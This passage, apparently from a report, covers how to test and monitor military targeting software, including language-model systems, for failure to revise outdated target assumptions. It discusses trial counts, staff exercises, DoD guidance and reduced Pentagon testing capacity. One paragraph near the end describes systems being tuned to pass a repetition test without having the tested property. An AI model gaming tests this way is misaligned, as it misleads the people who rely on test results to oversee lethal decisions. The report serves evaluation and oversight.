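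| Counts copies as new reports | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Adopts whatever the latest report says | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The system that adopts the latest report fails the seeded contradictions because it reverses after one report when three are needed.

### A benchmark from robotics

A non-military benchmark already combines several of these tests. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (Bezerra and Yamazaki, 2026) uses 350 generated scenarios in which robots and sensors report whether an object is in a normal or abnormal state. In some scenarios the evidence should reverse the first belief, while in others it is too weak to do so. Some reports arrive late and describe an outdated state, and some corrections replace earlier claims.

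The benchmark's answer key gives the correct probability after every report. It calculates how much a report should count from

effective accuracy = 0.5 + (stated confidence − 0.5) × reliability of the source

A sensor that reports 90% confidence but has a reliability of 0.5 counts as 70% accurate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3 instead of 9.

The researchers tested four fairly small language models. The models' accuracy rose and fell as reports came in, so a score based only on the final answer would have missed serious failures along the way. In targeting, an attack may take place during one of those failures. Weaker models also lost many points because their answers did not refer to the right object. A targeting test should score this separately, because a system that attaches a contrary report to the building next door leaves its assumptions about the target unchanged.

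### How many trials are enough

If a system has a probability p of failing to revise an assumption in any one trial, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. A run of 300 trials without a failure is therefore evidence, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

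The calculation requires independent trials. If testers make ten versions of each of 30 sites by changing the light or the wording, and the system always gets the same result on all ten versions of a site, the 300 tests count as only 30 independent trials. Zero failures then supports a failure rate below about 10%. The limit also applies separately to each kind of case, so showing a failure rate below 1% for old records, for a single dissenting sensor and for relayed reports takes 300 trials of each.

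Checking calibration takes a similar number of test sites. Under the draft requirement, stated probabilities must be within five percentage points of the actual frequencies for each kind of evidence. If about a third of the sites in a group are military, testers need about 340 sites of known status to measure the share that precisely.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often a system receives contrary evidence. If 5% of the records behind the 13,000 targets hit in the first month of the war with Iran had been out of date, and a system had received contrary evidence about all of them, that rate would have left six or seven wrong targets uncorrected.

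Flying 3,000 test missions for each version of a system is impractical, so most trials would have to use recorded or simulated data, with a smaller number of live exercises to check that the simulation behaves like the real sensors.

### Testing the staff along with the software

An attack may still go ahead after the software revises its estimate correctly. Suppose testers plant 100 contradictions during an exercise. The software lowers 90 estimates below the threshold, the staff withdraw approval for 60 of those targets, and the stop order arrives in time for 54. The software scores 90% and the whole team 54%. Recording the result at each stage shows how many failures came from the software, the staff's decisions and late stop orders. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, similarly warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

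The staff must not know which reports are planted, or when. Some sessions should contain no contradictions, because a team that expects them could otherwise score well by cancelling everything. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want evaluations of decision-support systems to include scenarios with time pressure. These tests should include it too, because an officer who might open the report behind a warning if given ten minutes may not do so if given thirty seconds.

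Testers can run twin trials with people as well. Two groups of teams receive the same reports, but one group's database lists a naval base and the other's has no entry. Each team states its odds after every report, and the average gap between the two groups' log-odds should not grow. Adding a third group with the same data but no targeting software would show whether the software helps.

Teams differ from one another far more than copies of a program do, so these comparisons need many teams. If 60% of teams withdraw a wrong target with the old display and 90% would do so with a new one, a trial needs about 32 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Navy's trial of the TADMUS display had eight teams.

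### Monitoring in use

Tests before deployment cannot cover every condition in a war, but the system can also record how it revises its estimates in use. The software would store each estimate before and after a new report, along with the report's source and arrival time. If one kind of report lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.4 in testing but lowers them by only 0.7 in use, the system is giving it half the weight. That may be a fault, or the reports may have become less reliable, so someone has to examine a sample of the reports.

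A force can also do twin runs on live cases. Each night, software could copy a random sample of the day's nominations to a separate computer, remove the old target record from one copy, and replay the reports. A widening gap between the two runs would show that the record is influencing how the system interprets new evidence. No attack depends on the result, and nobody has to know what is actually at the site. However, the test covers only the reports that reached the system, so independent checks on random nominations are still necessary.

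Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the results. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend placing data and evaluation support teams at each major command, and those teams seem well suited to this work.

### What official guidance asks for

In Manual 5000.101, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) tells organisations that test military AI to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must evaluate the AI together with its users, including whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also try attacks that manipulate the AI's data. For systems in service, the manual calls for detecting changes in the data promptly and supporting automatic alerts and a return to earlier versions.

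A test of revision would fit easily into this process, but the manual doesn't call for one. It names accuracy, precision and recall as metrics for AI models, and a locked-in system can score well on all three. Test plans must also explain how to derive further metrics for a particular system, so an office could add twin runs and seeded contradictions without waiting for new policy.

The manual defines AI-enabled systems broadly enough to include non-weapon software, so it can cover programs that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But it doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, with an update promised when test methods for them mature, so as written it excludes the language models in Maven. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and DoD (2025) added a companion volume for autonomous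 systems that September.

The defence act for 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, which is another opportunity to test resistance to the bias. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing of targeting software before that framework is ready.

Published tests of belief revision, including DERELAB, the Martingale Score and the robotics benchmark, all use invented, academic or civilian material. Armed forces may run similar tests in secret, but no results are public.

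### Fewer testers and fewer public results

The Pentagon's operational test office, which issued the manual, has shrunk since Hegseth ordered its reorganisation in May 2025. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers put the original number of posts at 126. They also cite GAO, and the documents don't explain the difference.

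GAO reported that after the job losses, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. According to the lawmakers' letter, staff also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. That would matter here because testing whether assumptions are revised requires archived cases with established correct answers.

The lawmakers write that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). As of May, the office had not sent Congress a required report on how the reorganisation affected testing (Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

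Policy has moved towards speed. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth listing test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". A special team can waive requirements not in statute, which presumably includes parts of the manual, since much of it is department policy.

In the Pentagon office that should write guidance on AI testing, the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The parent office has since become the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered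 rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven program, so it is hard to tell who would have to act on a failed test.

### Limits of the tests

Tests that use seeded contradictions or decoys require testers to know how strong the planted evidence is. If a site starts at a probability of 0.95 and experts disagree about whether a planted picture has a likelihood ratio of 2 or 8, the correct estimate could be 0.90 or 0.70, respectively. Testers can avoid most disputes by using objects they placed themselves or by accepting any result within the experts' range. Even artificial cases need checking. An independent expert initially agreed with the robotics benchmark's answer key in 29 of 35 sampled cases. The other six exposed a flaw in the rules, which Bezerra and Yamazaki then fixed.

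A test result also applies only to the kinds of cases that testers thought of. A system that succeeds in three thousand tests with repainted buildings and outdated records may still fail when a base moves into a school overnight. Past mistakes are a good source of scenarios, and a separate team paid to invent difficult ones would add more. But neither method can measure how often the system would fail in situations that nobody imagined.

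Developers may tune a system to the test. A program could pass the repetition test by deleting reports with matching text and still count a paraphrase as new. To guard against this, testers can keep their cases secret, change the wording and replace cases they have used. Training a system for the property being tested is legitimate, but it can have side effects. The models that Huang and colleagues trained to ignore relays also handled unfamiliar wording and longer chains better. But their probabilities were somewhat less accurate than those of models without the special training when starting odds and source records were outside the training range.

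Retraining or replacing a model invalidates earlier test results, and changing its instructions or the software around it can too. Tests of the software alone are quick to repeat. At 20 seconds a run, 3,000 pairs of twin runs take about 33 hours of computing, and several machines can share the work. Tests with staff take weeks to arrange, so if a supplier replaces the language model between exercises, the force has to delay the new model until the next exercise or use it without knowing how the staff will work with it.
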